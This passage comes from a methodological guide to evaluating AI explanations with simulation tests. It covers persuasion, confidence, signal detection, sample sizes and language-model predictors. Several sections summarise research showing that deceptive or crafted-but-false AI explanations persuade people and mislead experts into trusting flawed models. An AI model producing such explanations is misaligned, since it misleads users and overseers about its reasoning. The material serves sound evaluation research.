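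*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* uses a milder version that avoids this problem. It compares the most influential sentence with a random sentence from the same passage, in the same template. For one of the three models, the most influential sentence raised exact matches by 16.9 points and a random one by 4.5, so about a quarter of the gain would have come from quoting any sentence. The other 12 points depended on the choice of sentence, which is good evidence that the attribution method found something useful. Some of those points may not reflect information about the model, though, because the predictor couldn't see the passage and an influential sentence may also have helped by containing more of the facts that questions tend to be about.

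A test of persuasion should use a false reason that fits both the visible details and the model's answer. The mismatched loan explanation fits both, since the applicant earns $3,000 and the model refused her, but it is false because the model has no minimum income. An explanation written by a different model that gave the same answer can serve the same purpose. Chen and colleagues made a different kind of comparison when they forced a model to explain answers it hadn't chosen, because this changed the answer as well as the reason.

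A mismatched explanation can still produce good predictions if its false rule usually agrees with the true one. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) show in *How do I fool you?* that an explanation can reproduce a model's outputs perfectly while using entirely different features, because features in real data are often correlated. They designed explanations that favoured features users considered relevant and left out those users considered problematic. In a study with experts from law and criminal justice, such explanations could mislead people into trusting a seriously flawed model.

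Suppose the bank's model refuses everyone from certain neighbourhoods, and nearly everyone who applies from those neighbourhoods earns less than $3,500. The explanation "the minimum income is $3,500" would then let people predict almost every decision correctly. In a simulation test with ordinary applicants, it would do about as well as the true explanation, and the experimenter might conclude that the reasons didn't matter. The comparison works only with applicants for whom the two explanations lead to different predictions, such as someone well paid from one of the refused neighbourhoods.

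### Deliberately persuasive explanations

The remaining comparison makes the explanation more persuasive to test the effect of persuasiveness alone. The best evidence comes from experiments on belief and reliance. The three discussed below are not simulation tests, but they show how a convincing explanation changes people's judgement.

Danry and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, collected 23,840 judgements from 1,192 people. Deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than either honest explanations or deceptive classifications without explanations. One possible reason they outperformed honest explanations is that people already accept many true statements, which leaves less room to change their minds. Whatever the reason, false explanations can be convincing. If a simulation test has only a no-explanation baseline,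 its choice of items is the only protection against this.

Marusich and colleagues varied persuasiveness directly. They divided 320 people recruited online into eight groups of 40, with four conditions on each of two datasets. Participants judged either whether a school student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain income. In every condition, they saw the person's details and a prediction from GPT-4o. Three of the four conditions added an explanation, which the researchers had prompted GPT-4o to write neutrally, "using a persuasive style" or in "a propaganda and logical fallacies style".

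The prompts visibly changed the explanations. For one student, the neutral explanation described the number of absences as low and the study hours as reasonable, and concluded that the student was well placed to pass. The extreme version described the student as "destined to pass the class" and any other view as a "baseless attack". The explanations were roughly similar in length and reading level, so these probably can't account for differences between conditions.

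After six practice cases, each participant judged 20 people. For each one, they rated their confidence from 1 to 7 and then learned whether they had been right. Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that more persuasive explanations would make people follow the AI more often and judge less accurately. They also expected confidence to be a worse guide to accuracy.

Accuracy did not differ detectably between the four conditions (p = .44). Reliance did differ (p = .03), but not as the researchers had expected. Only the neutral explanation produced significantly more reliance than the prediction alone. The mildly persuasive version came close to significance, and the extreme version had less effect, perhaps because people found it unconvincing. Persuasion did not detectably change how well confidence tracked accuracy.

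More reliance on a mostly correct AI would normally improve accuracy. Marusich and colleagues looked into this in an exploratory analysis, meaning one they had not planned in advance. Much of the rise in reliance came from cases where the AI was wrong. In a choice between two answers, following correct advice always gives the right answer and following wrong advice always gives the wrong one. If p is the share of advice that is correct, then:

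change in accuracy = p × (rise in following correct advice) − (1 − p) × (rise in following wrong advice)

GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time. If people followed its advice 5 percentage points more often, whether it was right or wrong, their accuracy would rise by 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points, which an experiment of this size could easily miss. If they followed correct advice 3 points more often and wrong advice 7 points more often, their accuracy wouldn't change.

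Other exploratory results weakly support the same conclusion. People took longer to answer after reading the extreme explanations. About 30% of participants were more accurate than the AI when they saw the prediction alone or a neutral explanation, compared with about 23% in the two persuasive conditions, but this difference was not statistically significant.

Marusich and colleagues asked participants to judge the true answer while the model's answer stayed on screen. Participants had nothing to predict about the model, so this was not a simulation test. The experiment is evidence about persuasion. It suggests that a plain explanation can make people follow a model more often without improving their own judgements, and that extra rhetoric doesn't necessarily increase the effect. It doesn't show whether the same explanations would have helped people predict GPT-4o's verdict on the next student.

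The conditions also differed in content as well as style. The extreme explanation for that student argued that a school close to home leaves more time for study, a point the neutral version never made. Marusich and colleagues acknowledge that, because they used exaggerated and manipulative language, they did not vary persuasiveness alone. Adding a reason would be a serious problem in a simulation test, because it might give participants real information about the model.

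*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) found a less negative pattern. Its 240 participants judged whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right on 75% of the listings. Half also saw explanations, which raised the share of correct decisions by about 3 percentage points (one-sided p = .025). People followed correct advice 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without. They overruled wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, but this difference was not significant.

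The formula above gives the same gain of about 3 points, since 0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3 = 2.95. Mishra and colleagues warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. The AI was more accurate than the participants, so anything that made them follow it more often would have improved their decisions. Someone who always followed it would have scored 75%, while the best of the four groups averaged 66.9%.

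The same experiment also tested a persuasive cue that contained no information about whether the AI's advice was right. Some participants saw two separate verdicts, one based on the car's photographs and one on its specifications. The researchers selected the listings so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not these verdicts agreed. When the verdicts agreed, showing them made people follow correct advice more often (80.0% instead of 70.8%) but overrule wrong advice less often (25.0% instead of 37.5%). Participants apparently treated the agreement as confirmation. When the verdicts disagreed, showing them made almost no difference.

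In a simulation test, a forceful explanation could similarly anchor participants to the model's answer. Their scores would then depend on how often the model repeats that answer, just as decisions in the car experiment depended on the AI's accuracy.

### Crossing fit with persuasive style

If forceful wording raises confidence in a simulation test, adding a single persuasive condition can't show whether the wording is harmless encouragement for people who have understood the model or also works when the explanation is false. Experimenters can find out with a two-by-two design. Half of the explanations match the model and half don't, and half of each kind are plain and half persuasive. The experimenter randomly assigns each participant to one of the four combinations, and everyone predicts the same items.

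For the loan model, the two matching explanations are the real one and the persuasive one from the table at the start of this section. The plain mismatched explanation is the one about the $3,500 minimum. Its persuasive version could be "No responsible lender could approve this. She scrapes by on $3,000 a month, and the minimum is $3,500." Each persuasive version keeps the facts and the rule of the plain one. Editing the plain version is safer than asking a language model for a new explanation, which may contain other reasons, as happened with the school close to home.

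Before the main experiment, a separate group of readers should check the texts. The texts are suitable if these readers rate the persuasive versions as more convincing than the plain ones, name the same rule after reading either version of an explanation, and find the false rule about as plausible as the true one without knowing which is true. If the false rule is much less plausible, participants may reject it and do worse for that reason, which would make the real explanation look more informative than it is.

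Only one of the five earlier edits to the refused applicant's details, the fall in repayments to $900, leads to different predictions under the debt rule and the income rule. The experimenter should therefore add more test items that separate the rules, such as the applicant who earns $5,000 and repays $2,000. The model refuses him, but anyone who believes it only requires a minimum income of $3,500 will predict approval.

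The following figures are invented. They show prediction accuracy and average confidence, rated from 1 to 5, on items with two possible answers, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| | Plain | Persuasive | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation matches the model | 64%, confidence 4.0 | 65%, confidence 4.5 | 64.5%, confidence 4.25 |
| Explanation does not match | 50%, confidence 3.9 | 44%, confidence 4.5 | 47%, confidence 4.2 |
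| Average | 57%, confidence 3.95 | 54.5%, confidence 4.5 | |

A main effect is the difference that one factor makes on average across both levels of the other:

effect of fit on accuracy = 64.5 − 47 = 17.5 points

effect of style on accuracy = 54.5 − 57 = −2.5 points

effect of fit on confidence = 4.25 − 4.2 = 0.05

effect of style on confidence = 4.5 − 3.95 = 0.55

In this imaginary experiment, accuracy depends almost entirely on whether the explanation is true of the model, and confidence almost entirely on how it is written. True explanations raised accuracy by 17.5 points over false explanations of the same answers, which is what we would hope to see if they are useful. The 0.05 difference in confidence is more worrying, because it means participants couldn't tell true explanations from false ones. Those given true explanations learned about the model because they believed what they read,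 and they would have believed false explanations too.

The average effect of style on accuracy is misleading on its own. Persuasive wording raised accuracy by 1 point when the explanation was true and lowered it by 6 when it was false, an interaction of 7 points. Persuasive wording probably made people apply the explanation more consistently, which does little harm if the explanation is true but leads to more wrong predictions if it is false. Confidence rose by about the same amount with true explanations (0.5) as with false ones (0.6). People given persuasive false explanations were the most confident and predicted worse than chance.

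A test that mainly measured persuasion would give quite different results. Suppose, again with invented figures, that accuracy was 64% with plain matching explanations and 69% with persuasive matching ones, compared with 63% and 68% for the mismatched versions. The effect of fit would be 1 point and the effect of style 5 points. Participants would gain almost as much from a false account of the model as from a real one. Comparing the real explanations only with a group that scored 55% without explanations would hide this, because it would show a gain of 9 to 14 points. Given these results, the experimenter should suspect that participants could score well by guessing the truth or anchoring, or that the two rules rarely lead to different predictions.

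The two-by-two design still needs a group without explanations. An effect of fit compares true explanations with false ones, so it can come from the true ones helping people or the false ones misleading them. In the first set of figures, if people without explanations scored 50%, the plain matching explanation added 14 points. If they scored 64%, it added nothing, and the whole difference came from the false explanations misleading people.

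Five groups require many participants, and the experimenter has to tell those in the mismatched groups afterwards that their explanations were false. A team that can run only one group besides the usual two should probably choose the plain mismatched explanation. Like a placebo, it controls for the presence of a reason, but it also controls for the effect of that reason being specific and believable. The persuasive versions matter more when the explanations come from a system trained to please its readers, because real users will meet forceful explanations of both kinds.

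## What to record and how to analyse it

Experimenters can misread a simulation test if they record only whether each prediction was right, even when the test items and comparison explanations are good. The most direct recent evidence from people is Hong and Roth's experiment, published in January 2026, in which participants became much more confident when they saw explanations but hardly more accurate.

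### More confident, but barely more accurate

Hong and Roth asked 28 student volunteers to predict how GPT-4 would answer yes/no general-knowledge questions. In the first phase, participants saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question. They rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that they could work out GPT-4's answer to the follow-up, then predicted that answer and wrote a short reason. In the second phase, they did the same with GPT-4's explanation added.

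Each of the 50 original questions had seven follow-ups. Language models wrote three of them, and had to be able to guess each answer from GPT-4's original answer. The other four came from fixed types of edit. A presupposition flip changes a condition that the original answer depends on. For example, one original question asks whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley, and the follow-up asks whether they could if they had the size, shape and weight of pins. Contextualisation adds a relevant fact, lexical substitution swaps a key term for a related one, and scalar adjustment changes a word such as "all" to "some".

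Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, while accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. The table gives accuracy for each type of follow-up.

| Follow-up question | Without explanation | With explanation | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | −2 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | +1 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% | 0 |
| Presupposition flip | 36% | 40% | +4 |
| Contextualisation | 76% | 82% | +6 |
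| Lexical substitution | 76% | 80% | +4 |
| Scalar adjustment | 82% | 84% | +2 |
| All | 61.4% | 63.4% | +2.0 |

Each type covers 100 predictions per phase, so the largest gain is six more correct predictions. The margin of error on each change is more than 10 points if we treat the predictions as independent. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations consistently improve accuracy for both people and language models, but the claim about people seems too strong.

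The instructions may have caused some of the rise in confidence. They encouraged participants to quote the explanation when giving their reasons, which suggests it should be useful. They also described it as the robot's reasoning "for the follow-up question", but the explanation on the sample screen is about the original bowling question and ends with "So the answer is no". Participants who took the instructions literally would have thought the explanation gave GPT-4's answer to the follow-up question, which was the answer they had to predict. This would have made them very confident and anchored them to the original answer.

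### How uncertain is a two-point gain?

Each phase produced about 700 predictions. If we treat them all as independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference in accuracy is:

1.96 × √(0.614 × 0.386 / 700 + 0.634 × 0.366 / 700) ≈ 0.05

So the explanations could have lowered accuracy by about 3 points or raised it by about 7.

This calculation assumes that different people answered in each phase. Hong and Roth's participants apparently made the same predictions twice, which allows a paired analysis. McNemar's test ignores predictions that were right both times or wrong both times, and compares the number that improved with the number that got worse:

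z = (improved − worsened) / √(improved + worsened)

A value of z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level. Two per cent of 700 predictions is 14. If 27 predictions improved and 13 got worse, z is 14 / √40, or 2.2, which is significant. If 107 improved and 93 got worse, the net gain is still 14, but z is only 1.0. Hong and Roth do not report how many predictions improved and how many got worse, so a paired analysis could make the result look stronger or leave it about as uncertain as before.

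Both numbers are worth publishing even when the net gain is clear. If explanations improve 27 predictions and worsen 13, they affect few predictions, but mostly for the better. If they improve 107 and worsen 93, they affect many predictions and do harm almost as often as good, as we would expect if participants found the explanations convincing but uninformative.

Neither calculation accounts for clustering in the predictions. Some people are better at the task than others, and the follow-ups to one question share the same original answer, so a single confusing explanation can lead to several wrong predictions. Ignoring these clusters usually makes a result look more certain than it is. Researchers usually handle them with a mixed-effects model, which estimates the average effect of explanations while letting people and questions differ, both in overall accuracy and in how much the explanations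 help. Practice could also account for some of the gain, and no analysis can rule this out because no group repeated the task without explanations.

### Why participants predicted what they did

In the written reasons quoted earlier, one participant found a usable criterion in an explanation and another was misled by a plausible detail. Other written reasons suggest why the explanations often made no difference. Some follow-ups were so close to the original question that participants had already predicted correctly by assuming GPT-4 would answer the same way. One participant wrote that an explanation about harbor seals at the National Zoo in Washington further supported their answer, which was already correct, so the explanation could increase their confidence but not their score.

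In other cases, the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation didn't cover. According to one explanation, a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 "if all conditions align". The follow-up changed the conditions, and the participant wasn't sure whether GPT-4 would still give the same answer. Such doubt is useful evidence that an explanation is incomplete, but a yes/no prediction doesn't record it.

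Hong and Roth chose these examples to illustrate their results and don't say how common each kind of reason was. A stronger analysis would classify every reason. Two people who don't know which predictions were correct could mark whether the participant applied a rule from the explanation, repeated the original answer, relied on their own knowledge or guessed. If explanations teach people about the model, participants should apply rules from them more often, and the predictions they make that way should be more accurate than the rest. Participants may not know why they made a prediction, so their reasons can only supplement the accuracy figures.

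Hong and Roth also handled guessing sensibly. They required participants to choose yes or no every time, but asked those who had no idea to give the lowest confidence rating and say in their reason that they had guessed. This keeps every item in the score while separating guesses from informed predictions.

### Anchoring, and how the model judges differed

Hong and Roth measured anchoring as the share of predictions that repeat the model's original answer. They calculated it for two language models that acted as predictors, which they call judges, but not for their human participants. The weaker judge was GPT-3.5 Turbo and the stronger was GPT-4.1.

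With GPT-4's explanations, the stronger judge repeated the original answer less often for every type of follow-up, by 2 to 10 percentage points. For the weaker judge, the change ranged from a fall of 24 points to a rise of 1. This anchoring usually fell further when the original answer had been wrong, by as much as 30 points. Hong and Roth take this as a sign that explanations help judges correct for the model's mistakes.

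Less anchoring may not be an improvement, because the judges' task was to predict the model, and a model that has made one mistake may well make a similar one on the next question. A judge that moves away from a wrong answer may be moving towards the correct answer rather than the model's. Whether less anchoring helps depends on how often the model changed its answer. Across the full set of questions, it did so on 35% of contextualised follow-ups and 53% of presupposition flips. Someone who always repeated the original answer would therefore score about 65% on contextualised follow-ups and 47% on presupposition flips, a difference of 18 points.

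Before they saw explanations, people did even worse than that on presupposition flips, getting 36% correct. The editing instructions called for conditions that would reverse the correct answer, so participants may have expected GPT-4 to change its answer more often than it did. An anchoring rate for people would have shown whether this was the reason.

The explanations seemed to help the judges far more than they helped people. Averaged over all the models and types of question, accuracy rose by about 30 points for the weaker judge and 15 for the stronger. But the judges, unlike the participants, could decline to guess, and Hong and Roth counted this as a wrong answer. Most of the gain came from guessing more often. On follow-ups written by GPT-4, with GPT-4's step-by-step explanations, the weaker judge's results were:

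| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of items on which it guessed | 56.6% | 91.4% |
| Accuracy when it guessed | 84.3% | 88.2% |
| Accuracy counting refusals as wrong | 47.6% | 80.7% |
| Accuracy if each refusal became a coin toss | 69.3% | 85.0% |

The last row is calculated from the others and is closer to what participants had to do. In that row, the judge's gain falls from 33 points to about 16, which is still much more than people gained.

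The judges' predictions also often differed from people's. The weaker judge made the same yes/no prediction as the participants 60% of the time without explanations and 59% with them. The stronger judge agreed with participants 57% of the time in both phases, averaged over the types of follow-up. Two predictors guessing at random would agree 50% of the time.

### Telling knowledge from reluctance

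An experimenter can't tell from overall accuracy whether participants got better at spotting when the model changes its answer or just became less willing to predict a change. Signal detection theory separates the two. In a counterfactual test, the signal is a real change in the model's answer, so the hit rate H is the share of real changes that participants predict. The false-alarm rate F is the share of unchanged answers that they expect to change.

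Sensitivity, written d′, is how well they can tell the two kinds of item apart. The criterion, c, is how much evidence they need before they predict a change. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models deciding when to act, gives the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.6) is about 0.25. If d′ is zero, people can't tell changed answers from unchanged ones. A positive c means they are reluctant to predict a change.

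Suppose people flag 60% of real changes and 40% of non-changes before they see explanations. The table compares two things that might happen afterwards.

| | Real changes flagged | Non-changes flagged | d′ | c | Accuracy if a fifth of answers change | Accuracy if half change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before explanations | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0 | 60% | 60% |
| After: more reluctant | 40% | 22.4% | 0.51 | 0.51 | 70% | 59% |
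| After: better informed | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 | 70% | 70% |

In the "more reluctant" row, the explanations have convinced people that the model will stick to its answer but taught them nothing about when it changes, so their sensitivity is still 0.51. If a fifth of the answers change, this reluctance raises accuracy from 60% to about 70% (0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 77.6). That matches the "better informed" row, where people have learned something about when the model changes its answer. If half the answers change, the reluctant group's accuracy falls to 59%, which is one reason to balance changed and unchanged answers when choosing the items. Publishing both rates lets readers check even an unbalanced test.

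Misinformation researchers made this mistake when testing Bad News, an online game they designed to help people resist fake news. *Good News about Bad News* (2020) reported that the game worked, with a medium-to-large effect on how reliable players judged the test items to be. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham later reanalysed the data using signal detection. According to *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, they included three true posts that the original report had left out, and found that the game had changed players' general tendency to call posts true or false, not their ability to tell true posts from false ones.

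*Re-examining the bad news game* reports that players' bias towards calling posts false rose by 0.47 standard deviations, while their ability to discriminate between true and false posts rose by a non-significant 0.09. In a much larger sample of more than 14,000 people, discrimination did improve, by 0.17, but bias still changed more than twice as much. People who become suspicious of every post will seem to improve on a test made up mostly of false posts. Similarly, people who expect the model's answer to stay the same will seem to improve on a simulation test where it rarely changes.

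The formulas fail when someone flags all or none of the items of one kind, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) uses a common solution, which is to replace a rate of 0 with 0.5/n and a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of trials (in a simulation test, the number of items of that kind). With few items, however, the correction largely determines the result. Someone who spots four out of four changes gets a corrected hit rate of 87.5% and a z of 1.15, while someone who spots ten out of ten gets 95% and 1.64. If each person answers only a few items, it is better to estimate sensitivity for everyone together in a mixed-effects model.

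The formulas also assume that people's evidence follows bell curves of equal width for changed and unchanged answers. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) proposes this kind of analysis for explanations of recommendations, using measures that don't require bell curves. For most simulation tests, the choice of formula probably matters less than reporting the two rates.

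### Accuracy where the model is wrong

Better sensitivity doesn't prove that participants understand the model, because someone who knows the correct answers can often predict when a mostly accurate model will change its answer. Experimenters therefore also need to report participants' accuracy separately for items the model got right and items it got wrong.

The figures below are invented. The baseline is the participants in the earlier two-option example, who know 70% of the answers and predict whatever they think is true. When the model is right on 80% of items, two explanations raise their overall accuracy by the same amount.

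| | Model right | Model wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 30% | 62% |
| Explanation that teaches the subject | 80% | 20% | 68% |
| Explanation that teaches about the model | 74% | 44% | 68% |

Only the explanation that teaches people about the model helps in both of the first two columns. The figures for the model's errors will be much less precise than the others unless the items are balanced.

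It also helps to record what participants think the right answer is. The experimenter can then check how often participants are correct when they predict that the model will disagree with them. With the loan model, for example, someone might think an applicant deserves a loan but correctly predict that the model will refuse it. Asking for participants' own answers before every prediction could encourage them to confuse the two, so it is probably safer to ask in a separate round at the end.

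### Confidence on right and wrong predictions

A rise in confidence isn't necessarily a bad sign, because people who have learned how a model works ought to be more confident, mainly when their predictions are correct. An experimenter should therefore average confidence separately for right and wrong predictions. Suppose these averages are 75% and 65% without explanations. If explanations raise them to 90% and 80%, people have become equally more confident in both, and their confidence is no better a guide to which predictions to trust. If the averages become 85% and 60%, people have become better at recognising when they know the answer.

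Hong and Roth report only overall averages, but we can still work out something about the wrong predictions. Suppose participants gave the maximum rating of 5 to every correct prediction in the second phase. For the overall average to be 4.38, the wrong predictions must then have averaged:

(4.38 − 0.634 × 5) / 0.366 = 3.3

If participants rated their correct predictions any lower, this figure would be higher. So even in the most favourable case, their average confidence in wrong predictions with explanations was slightly higher than their average confidence in all predictions without explanations, which was 3.21.

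A five-point scale makes it hard to say how overconfident people are. Nobody told participants what probability each point stood for, so converting their ratings to percentages requires assumptions. If 1 meant a 50% chance of being right, 5 meant certainty and the steps were equal, their confidence rose from about 78% to 92% while accuracy rose from 61% to 63%, and the gap grew from 16 points to 29. For two-option items, experimenters should instead ask participants for their chance of being right, from 50% to 100%. They can then measure overconfidence by subtracting accuracy from average confidence. The question should come after the prediction, so that participants rate the prediction they have made.

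People can also be overconfident about explanations that are completely accurate. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues showed 200 people in the UK explanations of simple models that predicted the risk of chronic diseases. The models were transparent enough to check that every explanation was faithful. For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The explanation settled one statement but contained no information about the other, which was therefore always impossible to infer.

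For example, a bar chart of how important each medical measurement was to the model overall could show whether glucose was the most important. It couldn't show whether a higher body mass index and more insulin would raise the predicted risk, because the bars didn't give the direction of each effect. People correctly answered 68% of the questions that the bar charts could answer, and 85% for a diagram of how the prediction changed with two measurements. They did much worse at recognising when an explanation couldn't answer the question. Even for the type of explanation with the best results, only 39% correctly chose "cannot infer".

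On statements that the explanation settled, people who were right were more confident than people who were wrong. But on the other statements, people who read too much into the explanation were more confident than those who recognised its limits. This second difference was significant for the bar charts and for displays of the whole model, but not for the other two types. The question format may explain some of it. Someone who is unsure about a statement may choose "cannot infer" for that reason, which would count as a correct answer, and also report low confidence.

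This matters for simulation tests because participants usually have to go beyond what an explanation states. The loan participant went too far by treating the one-third debt limit as the only rule. The experimenter could add a few questions about what the explanation leaves open, such as "Does this tell you whether time in the job matters?"

### Thinking one understands

Psychologists call a related effect the illusion of explanatory depth. People think they understand how complicated things such as bicycles or the tides work until they have to explain them. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for this illusion in people who read explanations of a model that predicted whether borrowers would default. They tested 40 people over video calls with a moderator and another 107 online without one.

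Participants explored a table of 16 loan requests, in which coloured shading showed how much each detail raised or lowered the predicted risk. They could load more requests or invent their own. They then described in writing how the model worked, answered eight prediction questions and saw how many they had got right. After each stage, they rated their understanding from 1 to 7. The online group also gave a rating at the start, after seeing the predictions without explanations.

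| Average self-rated understanding | Online | With a moderator |
|---|---|---|
| After predictions alone | 4.33 | – |
| After explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing an account | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After the prediction test | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

In the online group, the explanations significantly raised self-rated understanding, but participants then got only 2.66 of the eight questions right, compared with the 1.86 they could expect from guessing. Their ratings fell only after they saw their results, not after they took the test, and ended up lower than before they had seen any explanations. The moderated group got 2.85 right and lost confidence earlier, when they had to write down how the model worked. They had also spent 9.8 minutes exploring the explanations, compared with 3.8 for the online group.

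The stage at which an experimenter asks people to rate their understanding can affect the ratings more than the explanations do. In the online group, the explanations raised the average rating by 0.42 points, and the test results lowered it by 0.99. Asking people to explain the model first may produce more realistic ratings, but apparently only if they put in some effort. Like the quality ratings in Hase and Bansal's experiment, these ratings cannot replace a prediction test.

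Chromik and colleagues' design can't show how much of the illusion came from the explanations. The online group rated their understanding at 4.33 out of 7 before seeing any explanations, and that rating may already have been too high. The explanations' effect on accuracy is also unknown, because nobody took the prediction test without them. Both effects could have been measured by including a group that went through the same stages without explanations.

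### How many people to test

Many published tests are too small to detect the effects they look for. Suppose the experimenter expects accuracy of 60% without explanations and 65% with them, and assigns different people to the two conditions. The usual aim is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the difference is real. The number of independent answers needed in each condition is:

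n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.05² ≈ 1,470

Here 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. Because the difference is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the number of answers needed. To detect the difference Hong and Roth found, 61.4% against 63.4%, this design would need about 9,200 answers per condition.

Answers from the same person aren't independent, so the experimenter needs more answers than this. If each person answers m items and any two of their answers have a correlation of r, the required number is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1) × r. With 20 items each and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so the experiment needs about 2,870 answers per condition, or about 143 people. The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption, and a small pilot study can give a better estimate.

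Testing the same people before and after they see explanations requires fewer answers, because each person serves as their own comparison. If a fifth of predictions change between right and wrong, and we ignore clustering, about 630 pairs of answers are enough to detect a 5-point gain. Adding a group that repeats the task without explanations removes most of this advantage, because the difference between two gains is estimated less precisely than either gain. Each group would then need about 1,260 pairs.

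Interactions require even larger samples. In the two-by-two design that crosses true and false explanations with plain and persuasive wording, detecting a 5-point interaction takes about twice as many answers per group as detecting a 5-point difference between two groups. Because the design has four groups instead of two, it needs about four times as many answers in total. Researchers who can't collect that many should decide in advance which single comparison matters most and choose their sample size for that.

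Giving each person more items only partly compensates for having fewer people. With the same correlation of 0.05, doubling the items per person from 20 to 40 reduces the number of people needed in each condition from 143 to about 108. Even with unlimited items, the experiment would need at least 74 people per condition, so a team that can recruit only 50 per condition can't make up the difference with a longer questionnaire.

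## Using language models as the predictors

A simulation test that needs 143 people in each condition is expensive, and a team comparing several explanation methods on several models would have to run it dozens of times. Many researchers therefore use language models as the predictors. These cost little and answer within seconds, and another team can rerun the test with the same predictor and instructions. They can also avoid the practice effects that complicate human tests. If each prediction starts a new conversation, researchers can test the same predictor on an item with and without the explanation, and the first answer won't affect the second.

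Like a person, a language model may still be persuaded to change its prediction because an explanation sounds right. The explanations that mislead models may differ from those that mislead people.

### Two early attempts

In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), Valerie Chen and colleagues proposed SimEvals, which use a machine-learning model in place of human participants. They train the model on the information participants would see, such as inputs and explanations, together with the correct answers to the task. If the trained model can't predict the answers for new cases, the explanations probably lack the necessary information, and there is little point in testing them on people.

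Training a model to stand in for the human predictor measures how much information the explanations carry rather than how convincing they are, because the model learns from the correct answers what each explanation implies. But the model can also use patterns that no person would notice. For example, the network described earlier, which guessed a system's verdicts from the positions of its highlights, would do well as a stand-in.

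*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4, which can read explanations without special training, as the predictor. The benchmark consists of yes/no questions on 12 topics related to AI safety, such as hiring decisions and harmful requests. GPT-4 estimated how likely a smaller language model was to answer yes. It received ten similar questions with the smaller model's answers and, in most conditions, an explanation of each answer.

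The design blocks several ways of guessing. GPT-4 never saw an explanation of the answer it had to predict, so the explanation couldn't reveal it. The questions had no objectively right answer, so an explanation couldn't help just by teaching the subject. The test questions also included details that appeared in none of the examples.

Mills and colleagues tried four kinds of explanation: a similar question that the model had answered differently, the model's own written reasoning, and two methods of weighting the words. Averaged over the topics, none of them helped GPT-4 more than the ten answered examples alone. GPT-4 was able to use good explanations, since its predictions improved when the researchers gave it explanations they knew to be true. However, the two models it predicted date from 2023 and have only 3 and 7 billion parameters, so the result is only weak evidence of how well current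 models explain themselves.

### Eighteen models and five predictors

Mayne and colleagues tested newer models on a much larger scale and found that explanations improved predictions. They drew 1,000 pairs of similar cases from each of seven datasets, covering heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income, staff turnover, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. Eighteen models from the Qwen, Gemma, GPT, Claude and Gemini families answered questions about the cases and explained their answers. Five language models then predicted each model's answer to the second case in a pair, with and without seeing that model's explanation of its answer to the first.

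Every model's explanations improved the predictions on average. The normalised gain, which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieved, ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen model to 36.5% for a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters. For the Gemma model, the calculation is:

(81.19 − 70.37) / (100 − 70.37) = 0.365

So its explanations corrected, on balance, just over a third of the predictors' mistakes. The normalised gain varied widely between tasks. Across all the models, it was 42.8% on diabetes but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas, where every Gemma model's explanations made the predictions worse.

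Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because models don't always give the same answer twice. Mayne and colleagues estimated the limit by asking two of the models the same questions repeatedly. For the largest Qwen model, a predictor that always chose the most likely answer would reach a normalised gain of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% using the model's explanations. For the largest Gemma model, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%.

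The gain also depended on who was predicting. The last column of the table is calculated from the first two.

| Predictor | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 33% |
| gemma-3-27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 36% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 23% |

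Dividing each predictor's gain by its room for improvement should make predictors with different starting points easier to compare, but the two strongest still gained less. They also made predictions for fewer than 20,000 pairs each, compared with about 122,000 for the others, so a different mix of items may explain some of the gap. Either way, a normalised gain depends on the predictor as well as the explanations.

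As noted earlier, part of the improvement came from predictors expecting fewer changes, so the explanations may only have made them more inclined to repeat the original answer. The published figures allow a partial check. With gpt-oss-20b as the predictor, the share of unchanged answers that it wrongly expected to change fell from 35.4% to 18.2%, but overall accuracy rose by only 10.9 points. If more than 63% of all answers stayed the same, this drop alone would have raised accuracy by more than 10.9 points, so gpt-oss-20b must have become worse at spotting the real changes.

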